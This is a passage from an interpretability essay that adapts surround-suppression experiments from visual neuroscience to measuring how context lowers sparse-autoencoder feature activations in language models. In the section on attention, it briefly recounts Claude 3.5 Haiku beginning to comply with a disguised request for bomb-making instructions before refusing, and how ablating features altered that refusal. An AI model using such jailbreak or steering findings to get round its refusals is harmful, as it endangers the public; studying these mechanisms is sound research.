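In a companion paper, *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround* (2002), the same team varied the direction in which the stripes drifted. They tested 34 neurons with all 64 combinations of eight directions in the centre and eight in the ring, and also with the centre alone and the ring alone. To keep the centre and ring separate, they made the hole in the ring at least as large as the centre, and large enough that the ring alone evoked almost no response.

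When the centre drifted in the neuron's preferred direction, a ring drifting the same way lowered the response by about 40 per cent on average. A ring drifting the opposite way was about half as effective, and rings drifting at right angles suppressed the response least. Taken alone, these results suggest that the surround has a fixed preference that matches the neuron's own.

When the researchers turned the central grating 45 degrees away from the preferred direction, the most suppressive ring direction usually turned with it. Reversing the centre's drift tended to reverse the most suppressive direction too. Suppression depended on the match between ring and centre, so a list of suppressive directions measured with one central grating would have been wrong for another. A feature's suppressors may likewise depend on which trigger is present, and testing several triggers, each in several contexts,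 can reveal this.

The specificity of the suppression also depended on the contrast of the centre. In 60 neurons, the matching ring suppressed the response to both high-contrast and low-contrast centres. A ring at right angles suppressed the response to a low-contrast centre but had no average effect on the response to a high-contrast one.

Some experiments have found that a surround that normally suppresses a cell can strengthen its response when the centre is weak. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) cites evidence that this can happen at low contrast, and proposes that the surround then helps to complete faint contours. Cavanaugh and colleagues suspect a simpler cause. The excitatory area extends beyond the centre as they measure it, so a ring can stimulate its outer part, and this matters more when little else is driving the cell.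 The same problem arises in text if the context contains a weak trigger of its own.

The suppressor's position also mattered. When the team replaced the ring with two small patches on opposite sides of the centre, patches with the preferred orientation tended to suppress most at the ends of the receptive field, where a line through the centre would continue. This resembles end-stopping. Patches at right angles to the preferred orientation tended to suppress most at the sides.

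Webb, Dhruv and colleagues (2005), in *Early and Late Mechanisms of Surround Suppression in Striate Cortex of Macaque*, varied the ring's stripe width, drift rate, orientation and contrast. They set the centre's contrast just below the level that would saturate the response. They analysed only neurons with an index above 0.2, so their averages describe neurons with clear suppression.

Many rings suppressed neurons that would not have responded to the same pattern in the centre. A flickering, evenly lit ring with no stripes often suppressed them very effectively. The strength of suppression hardly changed as the drift rate rose from 0.6 to 30 cycles per second, although the neurons themselves responded best at about 5. At the preferred stripe width, the index was 0.59 for rings with stripes at the preferred orientation and 0.46 for rings with stripes at right angles to it. This modest difference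 fits the finding that suppression is less specific when the centre is not at full strength.

A full-contrast ring can hide differences in sensitivity, so Webb and colleagues also measured the ring contrast that produced half the maximum suppression. The median was 18 per cent for rings with the preferred orientation and 44 per cent for evenly lit rings. For rings at right angles to the preferred orientation, it was 115 per cent, which is an extrapolated value because a screen cannot show contrast above 100 per cent.

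They then tried to remove one kind of suppression while sparing another. Prolonged exposure to a striped ring makes cortical neurons less sensitive to stripes. After such exposure, a ring with the preferred orientation needed a contrast of 57 per cent to reach half its effect, up from 13 per cent. Exposure to an evenly lit ring changed almost nothing. In another test, they showed the centre to one eye and the ring to the other. A striped ring kept 77 per cent of its effect, but an evenly lit ring flickering at the neuron's preferred rate kept only 14 per cent. Signals from the two eyes mostly combine beyond the input layers of V1, so the evenly lit ring probably acts earlier in the visual pathway than the striped one.

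Two rings that cause the same drop can therefore act through different mechanisms. This is likely in language models too. For example, the word "river" and a change of language could lower a feature's activation by the same amount through different mechanisms.

### Natural images and optimized surrounds

Gratings are much more regular than what an animal normally sees. *Flexible Gating of Contextual Influences in Natural Vision* (Schwartz, 2015) describes an experiment by Schwartz, Coen-Cagli and Kohn on 126 neurons in macaque V1. They showed photographs through a window about the size of the receptive field, and again at a larger size. Suppression varied greatly between photographs, and some surrounds raised the response. A standard normalization model, in which the surround always divides the response, predicted these differences poorly.

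A more flexible model did better. It applied the surround's division only to images it classed as homogeneous, meaning that the centre and surround were statistically related. *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, which introduced the idea, gives the example of a patch entirely within one object. A patch that includes parts of different objects is heterogeneous. As the model predicted, homogeneous photographs generally suppressed the neurons more than heterogeneous ones.

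The researchers checked this explanation by removing the structure from the surround. Enlarging a grating at the preferred orientation reduced the response to 26 per cent of its value for the small patch, whereas enlarging a patch of white noise left it at 96 per cent. They then kept the centres of ten photographs intact and scrambled the surrounds, destroying their contours but preserving their amounts of coarse and fine detail. The intact surrounds reduced the response to 34 per cent, and the scrambled ones only to 82 per cent.

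An experimenter can easily scramble text by putting the words of the context in random order, which keeps the vocabulary and length but removes most of the meaning. If the feature's response recovers, the suppression depended on more than the presence of certain words. The white-noise result suggests that random token strings might leave a feature's response unchanged even if coherent text would suppress it.

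Researchers can also compute surrounds instead of choosing them. In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues trained digital twins on recordings from mouse V1. For each neuron, they fixed the central image that excited it most and synthesized one surround to lower the response and another to raise it. When they showed these images to mice, the surrounds had the predicted effects. Surrounds that raised the response looked like natural continuations of the centre, while those that lowered it differed from what would be expected there in natural images. The researchers found similar patterns in macaque V1 using the same method.

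This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which surrounds that matched the centre suppressed most. Errors in the twins are unlikely to explain the conflict, because the twins also predicted the neurons' responses to classical gratings accurately. The results may differ because the experiments sampled different surrounds. An optimizer searches for extremes, which may be rare among photographs and absent from a set of gratings. Unlike a grating, a complicated image can also continue naturally without repeating itself.

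These results don't show whether suppressors in text will be similar to the trigger or unrelated to it. A context about finance could strengthen a feature's response to "bank", or it could weaken the response because the word adds little new information. An experimenter should therefore test both similar and unrelated contexts.

### The protocol for text

The following procedure adapts these designs to a feature. It is a proposal, apart from the published tests described along the way.

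To find the trigger, an experimenter starts with a text in which the feature is clearly active at some token, removes everything after that token, and then removes words from the beginning, recording the feature's value each time. Following Cavanaugh and colleagues' rule for the centre, the experimenter keeps the shortest text that gives at least 95 per cent of the highest activation at any length. The threshold is not based on the full text's activation because the full text may contain a suppressor. Masking the remaining words one at a time shows whether any are unnecessary.

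The first token of a text often has unusual activity in a transformer, so the trigger should not become the first token as the text is shortened. Starting every version with the same neutral opening prevents this. The procedure fails for features that respond to whole passages, such as those for a language or a style, because they have no short trigger to hold fixed.

The next experiment measures how the response changes as context grows. It restores the original text before the trigger in steps, for example 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, and records the pre-activation at the trigger, which gives the counterpart of a size tuning curve. Tian and colleagues' filter, which cut texts to ten tokens on either side, removed features that need distant context. To find features that distant context suppresses, one would look for those that become more active when the text is cut.

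Neutral context of the same length serves as a control for the original context at each length tested. The control is needed because a longer context also moves the trigger to a later position and gives the model more words to attend to, and either change could lower the response whatever the words mean. If the response falls similarly in both contexts, the original words are probably not responsible. If it falls only in the original context, and the drop appears between 16 and 32 tokens, the 16 tokens added at that step are the first to examine.

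Neutral text is harder to make than the plain grey screen that surrounds a grating, because repeating one filler word would be strange input for the model and any real sentence has a topic. A reasonable substitute is to average the feature's activation on the trigger over many ordinary passages about unrelated subjects.

The ring version, which keeps the distant context but replaces the words nearest the trigger with neutral ones, is also worth running. In V1, the growing patch and the ring often gave different results for the same area, and each revealed an effect that the other did not.

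Once it is clear that context lowers the response, the next step is to vary one property of the context at a time. The table lists some changes for a feature triggered by "bank".

| Property | Test context | Control | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | a sentence about a river | a sentence of the same form about a mountain | the sentence may contain a weak trigger |
| Negation | "She did not visit the bank" | "She did then visit the bank" | some negations come after the trigger |
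| Quotation | an opening quotation mark before the trigger | a comma in the same place | the closing mark comes too late to matter |
| Language | a preceding sentence in French | the same sentence in English | translations differ in token count |
| Speaker | the label "Sailor:" | the label "Tailor:" | the label may also suggest a topic |
| Distance | "river" 10, 50 or 200 tokens back | the same text with "river" replaced | the words in between may have effects |

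In the distance test, the total length should stay the same while the suppressor moves. Otherwise the experiment would change distance and length together.

Each row needs dozens of contexts, because any two sentences about rivers and mountains differ in many ways besides topic. Pairing each test context with its own control removes some of this variation. The spread of the differences matters as well as their mean, because an average drop of 3 could mean that every river sentence lowers the feature's activation by 3, or that half lower it by 6 and the rest have no effect. In the second case, the suppressor is something that only half of the sentences contain.

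The last step is to pair each context that had an effect with several triggers of different strengths, as in the 64 combinations of centre and ring. This shows whether the suppression depends on the trigger and whether it looks like subtraction or division.

### Only earlier words can act

A visual surround encloses the centre, but in a left-to-right model only earlier context can affect a feature's value at a given word. In "the bank of the river", the word "river" cannot change a feature's value at "bank" because it comes after it.

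The experimenter can use this to check the code. If changing the words after the trigger alters the feature's value at the trigger by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake, such as reading the value at the wrong token.

A later word can still affect the feature at later tokens. The feature might be active at "bank" and stay active for the rest of the sentence, unless "river" appears and the model switches to the other meaning. To detect this, the experimenter has to keep recording after the trigger and compare the feature's activation at the same later token in two texts, one with "river" and one with a neutral word in its place. Because the measurement is no longer taken at the trigger, this tests how long a response lasts.

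Word order also limits which properties of the context can affect the feature. English often puts negation before the object of a verb, as in "did not visit the bank", but negation comes after the noun in "the bank no longer exists". An experimenter who tested only the second form would find no effect at "bank" and might wrongly conclude that negation is irrelevant. Moving the recorded token to the end of the sentence, or rewording so that the property comes first, avoids this error. Models such as BERT use the words on both sides of a token, so the context can be a true surround.

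All of this influence passes through attention, which vision researchers have borrowed as a flexible way to model surround modulation. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) added self-attention to networks that predict the responses of cortical neurons, and this improved the predictions. Attention lets the effect of one part of the input depend on the content of another, so suppression in a transformer plausibly depends on the trigger, as it did in V1.

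Competition between features could produce a similar result. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* simulated units that compete to represent an image with little total activity. Surrounds with the same orientation as the center suppressed a unit more than surrounds at right angles to it, probably because they activated competitors whose receptive fields overlapped more with that unit's. The same could happen in a top-k SAE. Comparing a feature's activation with its pre-activation reveals such competition.

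### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an SAE feature responds to financial institutions and the people who work in them. The numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter writes 40 twelve-token contexts of each kind below and ends each text with one of four words: "baker", "cashier", "bank" or "lender". "Baker" is not a trigger, and the others are triggers of increasing strength. This takes 800 runs of the model. The table gives the average pre-activation at the final word.

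| Context | "baker" | "cashier" | "bank" | "lender" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | −2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| about a mountain | −2 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| about a river | −2 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| in French | −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| negated | −5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

An experimenter who tested only "bank" would find that the river and French contexts have the same effect: each lowers the value from 10 to 4. If the SAE uses a plain ReLU, these values are also the activations, and the suppression index is 0.6 in both cases.

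In the other columns, the river context leaves the responses to "cashier" and "lender" unchanged, so it suppresses the response to "bank" and not the feature in general. Presumably it makes the model interpret "bank" as the side of a river. The mountain context lowers the response to "bank" by only 1, so outdoor scenes in general don't explain most of the effect. A label such as "financial institutions, except when 'bank' follows a mention of a river" would describe the results.

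The French context halves every trigger's distance from −2, with a slope of (6 − 2)/(14 − 6) = 0.5, which looks like division. Because the context affects all three triggers, it is worth checking whether it also weakens unrelated features at the same words, which would make this a general effect of switching languages.

Negation lowers every value by 3, including the value at "baker", and its slope is 1, so it subtracts a fixed amount whether or not a trigger is present. The rectified activation at "baker" would be 0 in every row, so the drop there would not be visible.

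The experimenter could then replace each content word in the river contexts with a neutral one to look for the words that cause the river effect. If "river" matters, the next step would be to move it further from "bank" while keeping the total length the same.

### Optimizing the context

Testing properties one at a time can only find suppressors that someone thought to test. Fu and colleagues' method suggests a way to find others. A researcher could keep the trigger fixed and have a prompt optimizer change only the tokens before it, running the search once to raise the pre-activation and once to lower it. A context that lowers the feature is easier to interpret when compared with one that raises it.

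Graham and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, with the model's predicted next word as the target. Each of the 500 stories in ContextBench has a fixed beginning and ending. The optimizer can rewrite one sentence between them to make a chosen word more likely than the natural one at the end of the story. They measured success by the change in the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

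In one story, a hiker checks the forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit. The optimizer had to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant", and it changed the middle sentence so that the hiker "chose unsuitable gear". The researchers wanted this kind of result because the edit is readable and its effect makes sense.

Another story ends with economists judging a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound". To favour "rash", the optimizer filled the middle sentence with words such as "shingles", "fever" and "headache". The resulting sentence was nonsense, and it made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely.

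A search for suppressors could also easily find a shortcut. An optimizer set to lower a finance feature at "bank" might add words about rivers throughout the context. Those words would suppress the response to "bank", but they would reveal little about what lowers the feature when the financial meaning is clear. Graham and colleagues inspect their results by hand to separate informative shortcuts from artefacts. For a language model feature, the experimenter can also put each optimized context before several other triggers. If a context also lowers the response to "lender" and "cashier", its effect cannot come entirely from the second meaning of "bank".

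Optimizing for several triggers at once would build this test into the search. The optimizer would minimize the average pre-activation over "bank", "lender" and "cashier", each placed after the same context. Each step would need three runs of the model instead of one. The experimenter should also keep some triggers out of the search and check the result on them.

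## Tracing a decrease to the components that cause it

When a context lowers a feature's response, the component responsible could be an earlier feature with a negative weight, or an attention head that now brings different information to the trigger. Physiologists can rarely find the equivalent part of a brain, but researchers studying a language model can calculate what each earlier component contributes to a feature, then remove components and run the model again. The calculations are quick but sometimes wrong, so they work best for choosing which components to remove.

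### Splitting a response into excitation and inhibition

One way to calculate contributions comes from earlier work on image networks. Hamblin and colleagues found that participants struggled to identify the least activating images of later-layer features. They turned instead to images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense images.

The method starts with the activations *h* in an earlier layer. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the feature's value *f*, which measures how much *f* would change if that activation changed slightly:

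*S*<sub>i</sub> = *h*<sub>i</sub> × ∂*f*/∂*h*<sub>i</sub>

The result estimates how much activation *i* adds to the feature or subtracts from it. The method then sums the positive and negative contributions separately:

*E*<sup>+</sup> = Σ max(*S*<sub>i</sub>, 0)  and  *E*<sup>−</sup> = Σ max(−*S*<sub>i</sub>, 0)

If the contributions are additive, *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup> should correlate with the feature's value. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 randomly chosen outputs of several image classifiers. The correlation was almost perfect when they traced contributions from most of the networks' layers, but much lower when they traced them from the pixels.

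An image is maximally tense if both sums are large but the feature is near zero. To find examples, the researchers took images whose pre-activation was less than half a standard deviation below zero and picked the ten with the largest total of *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup>.

The toy feature shows what the split adds. Its inputs serve as the earlier activations, and its weights are the gradients.

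| Inputs present | *E*<sup>+</sup> | *E*<sup>−</sup> | Pre-activation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| suppressor | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| trigger, suppressor | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| trigger, helper, suppressor | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pre-activation is −1 both when there is no input and when the suppressor cancels the trigger, so it can't distinguish these cases. The two sums can. (They leave out the constant of −1, which belongs to no input.)

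Hamblin and colleagues tested this method only on images. To adapt it to text, an experimenter could use earlier SAE features or neurons as *h* and the target feature's pre-activation as *f*, because the gradient of a rectified activation is zero below the threshold. Ranking passages by the same rule could then find ones where a suppressor cancels a trigger, even if the experimenter has no guess about what the suppressor or the trigger is.

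### A curve detector, and a false lead from superposition

The main example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves with a particular orientation. Plain patches of colour contributed almost nothing to it, positive or negative. The images that activated it least contained curves with the opposite orientation.

Some of its tense images contained an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, and a map of the contributions separated the two. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different units of the earlier layer, so the map marked one region for both. To interpret these cases, the researchers synthesized one image that reproduced only the positive contributions and another that reproduced only the negative ones. In text, a single word could also excite a feature through one earlier feature and inhibit it through another. The experimenter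 would then have to compare the labels of those earlier features.

Large contributions of both signs don't always mean that an input matters to the feature. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). The features' directions then overlap, so they interfere slightly with each other, and some negative weights may exist only to cancel this interference.

Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), an exact solution needs two hidden units per number, or 12 in total. In a network with 12, each number contributed only to its own output. In networks with 10, 8 or 6, numbers also made positive and negative contributions to the outputs for other numbers. These contributions cancelled well enough for the networks to perform the task, but they looked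 like those of a maximally tense image.

A second toy task requires inhibition no matter how many hidden units the network has. The task is to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can do this with one unit that detects either input and excites the output, and another that detects both inputs together and inhibits the output. When the researchers reduced the number of hidden units, the false contributions appeared in this task too, alongside the real inhibition.

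In a full-sized network, nobody knows in advance which contributions are real. But interference should affect many features at once, so Hamblin and colleagues compared the images selected for 20 units in each layer. The units shared almost none of their most activating images. The images with the largest contributions overlapped much more in deeper layers, which suggests that many of them reflect interference. So a passage that looks tense for dozens of unrelated features is weak evidence about any one of them.

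### Negative edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply similar arithmetic to a chain of features in a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts MLP outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

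For a given prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the MLPs and add error terms to correct what the transcoder gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the scaling factors used in normalization. With these fixed, a feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's token embeddings and the error terms. An earlier feature *s* contributes

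*A*<sub>s→t</sub> = *a*<sub>s</sub> × *w*<sub>s→t</sub>

to the target feature *t*, where *a*<sub>s</sub> is its activation and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the combined weight of all direct paths between them. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. Active features have positive activations, so a negative edge means that *s* inhibits *t*. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

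The graph normally includes only active features, so it leaves out a fully suppressed feature and the edges that would explain its suppression. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two similar prompts and adding features that are active on only one of them. They also suggest removing active features to see which inactive ones turn on. The omission matters less to someone mapping suppression, because they have already chosen a feature and a context known to lower it, and can add that feature to the graph by hand.

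### Known entities and the "can't answer" features

A comparison of this kind produced the best-known example of one group of language model features inhibiting another. The same team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, then asked the same about Michael Jordan. The model did not recognise Batkin's name and replied that it could find no record of him. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan.

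The Batkin prompt activated a group of features that are also active when the model says it lacks information, which the researchers call "can't answer" features. These received positive input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user and from features for unfamiliar names. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and features for known entities and known answers had negative edges to them. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance.

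The researchers then raised the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt. This suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named an apparently random sport (chess, in one case). When they lowered the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The researchers also examined a real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar even though the model could not recall a paper. When the researchers reduced the activity of these features far enough, the "can't answer" features they had been inhibiting became more active, and the model declined to answer.

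However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Strong interventions can also weaken unrelated features through the model's rescaling step. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that extreme amplification leaves almost nothing but the amplified component after rescaling.

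### Later evidence from other models

Evidence from a different method supports the claim that recognising an entity affects refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already used SAEs to find directions for known and unknown entities. It reports that changing a chat model's activity along these directions could make it refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

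It is less clear that refusal is generally a default that other features switch off. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models from five families on answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured how strongly each model favoured beginning an answer over beginning a phrase such as "I don't know", and divided this preference among whole attention heads and MLPs. Even when a model eventually abstained, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80 per cent of its layers. Abstention appeared only after that, as a correction that was often too weak.

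The two accounts may still be compatible because of how Nguyen and colleagues classify components. Their procedure tends to label a component "commitment-promoting" if its contribution to answering is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if that contribution is never positive. Suppose an MLP contains "can't answer" features. It might contribute 0 on answerable questions, where known entities suppress those features, and −2 on unanswerable ones. The procedure would label this MLP commitment-promoting, but removing it would make the model answer more often.

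Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7 per cent of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and 3.4 per cent flipped the other way. But moderately amplifying the same components also made the models answer more, whereas amplifying my hypothetical MLP would not.

 The group probably mixes components with different roles, and whole heads and MLPs are too coarse to show whether one feature inhibits another.

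How often models make up answers also varies with the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on questions about invented entities, using 15 relations. Models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation was close to linear, meaning that a linear map roughly takes the model's representation of the subject to that of the answer. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Inhibition by known-entity features doesn't by itself explain why the same kind of unknown name produces different results for different relations.

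### Weights, attributions and ablation

These studies use weights, attributions and ablations as evidence. A weight describes how strongly one feature could affect another on any text. An attribution is that weight multiplied by the feature's activation on a particular text. Ablation means removing the feature, or setting it to an average value, and running the model again. If a suppressor has a weight of −2 and an activation of 3, its attribution is −6. Ablating it might raise the target's pre-activation by only 4, because other components also change.

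**Weights** between features that never occur together can be large without ever affecting the model. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight *V* by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

*V* × mean(*a*<sub>s</sub>*a*<sub>t</sub>) / mean(*a*<sub>t</sub>)

They note that this measure, called TWERA, handles inhibition poorly. If *s* completely silences *t* whenever *s* is active, the product *a*<sub>s</sub>*a*<sub>t</sub> is always zero, so the score is zero however negative the weight is. The ranking therefore misses the strongest suppressors and includes only partial ones. An experimenter who knows the trigger could instead multiply *V* by the average of *a*<sub>s</sub> over texts that contain the trigger, whether or not the target is active.

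Weights can predict some direct effects well. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used them to predict which output token each SAE feature most affects, then ablated features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer, ablating a feature changed the predicted token's score more than ablating a matched feature without a clear prediction did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose features with clear predictions and tested each on the text that activated it most. The ablations also test only what a feature writes to the residual stream, not predictions about which inputs raise or lower the feature itself.

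Predictions are weaker when the effect passes through other features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature's connections suggested that it was related to colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

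In a preliminary test on ten groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the feature in each group that would change the model's answer. It was scored on its average rank for the correct feature, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score improved from 0.457 with only the features' top examples to 0.381 when it also received their downstream connections, so the connections helped only a little. The connections were ranked by TWERA, which would have hidden strong inhibition.

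**Attributions** are more specific because they include the activations on the given text. Ameisen and colleagues tested a score based on a graph's edges and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating one feature on another. But the score ignores negative signs or drops negative edges, so the correlation doesn't measure how often a negative edge correctly predicts that ablation will raise the target. Predictions also became less accurate over several layers as small errors accumulated.

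Arora and colleagues obtained similar results with MLP neurons, which need no transcoder and leave no reconstruction error. Starting with 1,000 neurons, they kept about 10 per cent of the possible connections and still recovered over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb form. They ranked connections by absolute size, which keeps inhibitory ones.

Their study of questions about state capitals instead kept only neurons whose positive contribution to the leading outputs passed a threshold, which excluded neurons that lowered those outputs. From one of the circuits found by attribution, the researchers picked out six groups of neurons and changed the activations of each group. These changes could alter the model's top answer for five of the groups, but not for the "state" group.

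**Ablation** gives the most direct evidence, since it measures what happens in the model itself. It is also the slowest method, and its result depends on what replaces the component. Zero is a reasonable replacement for a feature that is usually inactive, but the average value in neutral contexts is better for a neuron that is rarely at zero.

### Suppression through attention

Attribution graphs can completely miss a suppressor that acts by changing where the model attends. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more information the head takes from that position. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so a word that attracts attention leaves less for other words.

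Suppose an attention head at "bank" gives 60 per cent of its attention to "loan", and that full attention to "loan" would add 10 to a finance feature. The head adds 6. Adding "river" to the text then attracts 60 per cent of the attention and leaves 20 per cent for "loan". If the information from "river" itself has no effect on the feature, the head's contribution falls to 2. A graph with the new attention pattern frozen would have an edge of +2 from "loan" and an edge of 0 from "river", with no negative edge, although "river" caused the whole decrease of 4.

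Freezing attention during an ablation hides the effect in the same way. If the experimenter removes the activity that "river" added but keeps the old attention pattern, "loan" still receives 20 per cent of the attention, so the feature doesn't recover. If the pattern can change, the contribution from "loan" may return to 6.

Freezing attention reversed the result of an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had begun to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, then started a new sentence with "However" and declined to continue. When researchers set the features for the start of a new sentence to zero, the model kept complying if attention was free to change, but mostly refused directly, without the "However", if attention was frozen.

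Attention may also be involved in the known-entity case. *Do I Know This Entity?* found that its entity directions disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention when they trace neuron circuits, so switching from transcoder features to neurons does not solve the problem.

Weights offer a partial solution. Liu and Deng used them to calculate how well each feature's contribution to a query would match every other feature's contribution to a key in the next layer. They then ablated the features that the calculation suggested should strongly direct or attract attention. Ablating a query-side feature typically affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature, and ablating a key-side feature typically had 9 to 37 times the effect. The same calculation could show whether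 a feature active at "river" should attract attention from "bank". It covers only the next layer, so it would miss effects that take several layers to develop.

### Removing the suppressor

The decisive test is to remove the proposed suppressing component while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the response to the trigger returns. The experimenter records the target's pre-activation at the trigger in a neutral context, in the suppressing context, and in the suppressing context with the component removed. The share of the decrease that the removal reverses is

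recovery = (*y*<sub>removed</sub> − *y*<sub>suppressed</sub>) / (*y*<sub>neutral</sub> − *y*<sub>suppressed</sub>)

In the earlier invented example, the finance feature's pre-activation at "bank" was 10 in a neutral context and 4 after a sentence about a river. If removing an earlier river feature raises it from 4 to 9, that restores 5 of the 6 lost units, a recovery of 83 per cent.

To remove an SAE feature, the experimenter subtracts its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream, as Liu and Deng do. This leaves everything else in the stream at that point intact, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The experimenter must then run the later layers normally and let attention change. Subtracting only the direct edge from the target's pre-activation would prove nothing, because the pre-activation is a sum and would rise by exactly the size of the edge.

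The experimenter should also remove the component in the neutral context. If the pre-activation also rises by 5 there, from 10 to 15, the component inhibits the feature equally in both contexts and does not explain why the river context lowers the pre-activation. Removing another feature of similar size that is active at the same position helps rule out the possibility that any similar disturbance to the model would have the same effect.

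If the response does not recover when a component is removed, the result is harder to interpret, because several components may suppress the same feature. Suppose the toy feature had two suppressors, each subtracting 2. With the trigger and both suppressors present, the pre-activation would be −3. Removing one suppressor would raise it to −1 but leave the response at zero. Someone who removed each suppressor in turn and recorded only the response would wrongly conclude that neither one suppresses the feature. Recording the pre-activation avoids this error, and removing both suppressors together would restore the full response of 1.

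The reverse test adds the component to a neutral context and checks whether the response falls. The component's activation should be about the same as in the suppressing context, to avoid the problems that strong interventions caused in the known-entity experiments.

Physiologists have performed versions of the removal test. Hartline and colleagues cut nerve connections in the horseshoe crab's eye. In the 1970s Adam Sillito applied bicuculline, a drug that blocks the main inhibitory transmitter, GABA, near cells in the cat's visual cortex. Many cells became less selective and responded to orientations or directions of movement that had previously had little effect.

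The drug also reached neighbouring cells, so some of the change could have come from their increased activity. In 1994 Mriganka Sur's laboratory instead blocked inhibition inside single cortical cells, and those cells remained selective for orientation. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez ran "virtual lesioning" experiments on the inhibitory connections of image networks in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (2024), and proposed their approach as a framework for testing inhibition in biological vision. In a network, the experimenter can remove an inhibitory component everywhere or remove only its connection to one unit, and can run both versions on the same input.

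## Separating specific suppression from other causes of a low response

A finance feature may respond less to "bank" after a sentence about a river even if the mention of a river didn't cause the drop. Another SAE feature may respond to the word in its place, the finance feature may often fail to respond to "bank" anyway, or any sentence of that length might have had the same effect. Each explanation requires a different check.

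### Absorption

Absorption happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs that the general feature seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

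Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the "short" feature also carried the information about the letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activity, to detect an initial S. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually was on its own words, so it added about as much of the S direction as the main feature did. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", but ablating only what remained of it after removing the probe's direction had no significant effect.

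This happens because training favors using few features. Suppose the model's activity is *g* for an ordinary word that starts with S and *g* + *s* for "short", where *g* and *s* are perpendicular and have length 1. Representing "short" takes two active features if a general feature writes *g* and a "short" feature writes *s*. It takes only one if the "short" feature writes *g* + *s* and the general feature is inactive. The general feature can be inactive on "short" but active on ordinary S words if its encoder weights are *g* − *s*, which give a pre-activation of 1 for *g* and of 1 − 1 = 0 for *g* + *s*.

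In a ReLU SAE, absorption can therefore pass the tests for suppression described so far. Adding *s* lowers both the pre-activation and the activation, and the encoder has a negative weight for *s*, but the language model still represents the initial S. Similarly, after "The Federal Reserve is the country's central", a feature for central banks might replace the general finance feature at "bank", and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the Federal Reserve suppresses the financial meaning.

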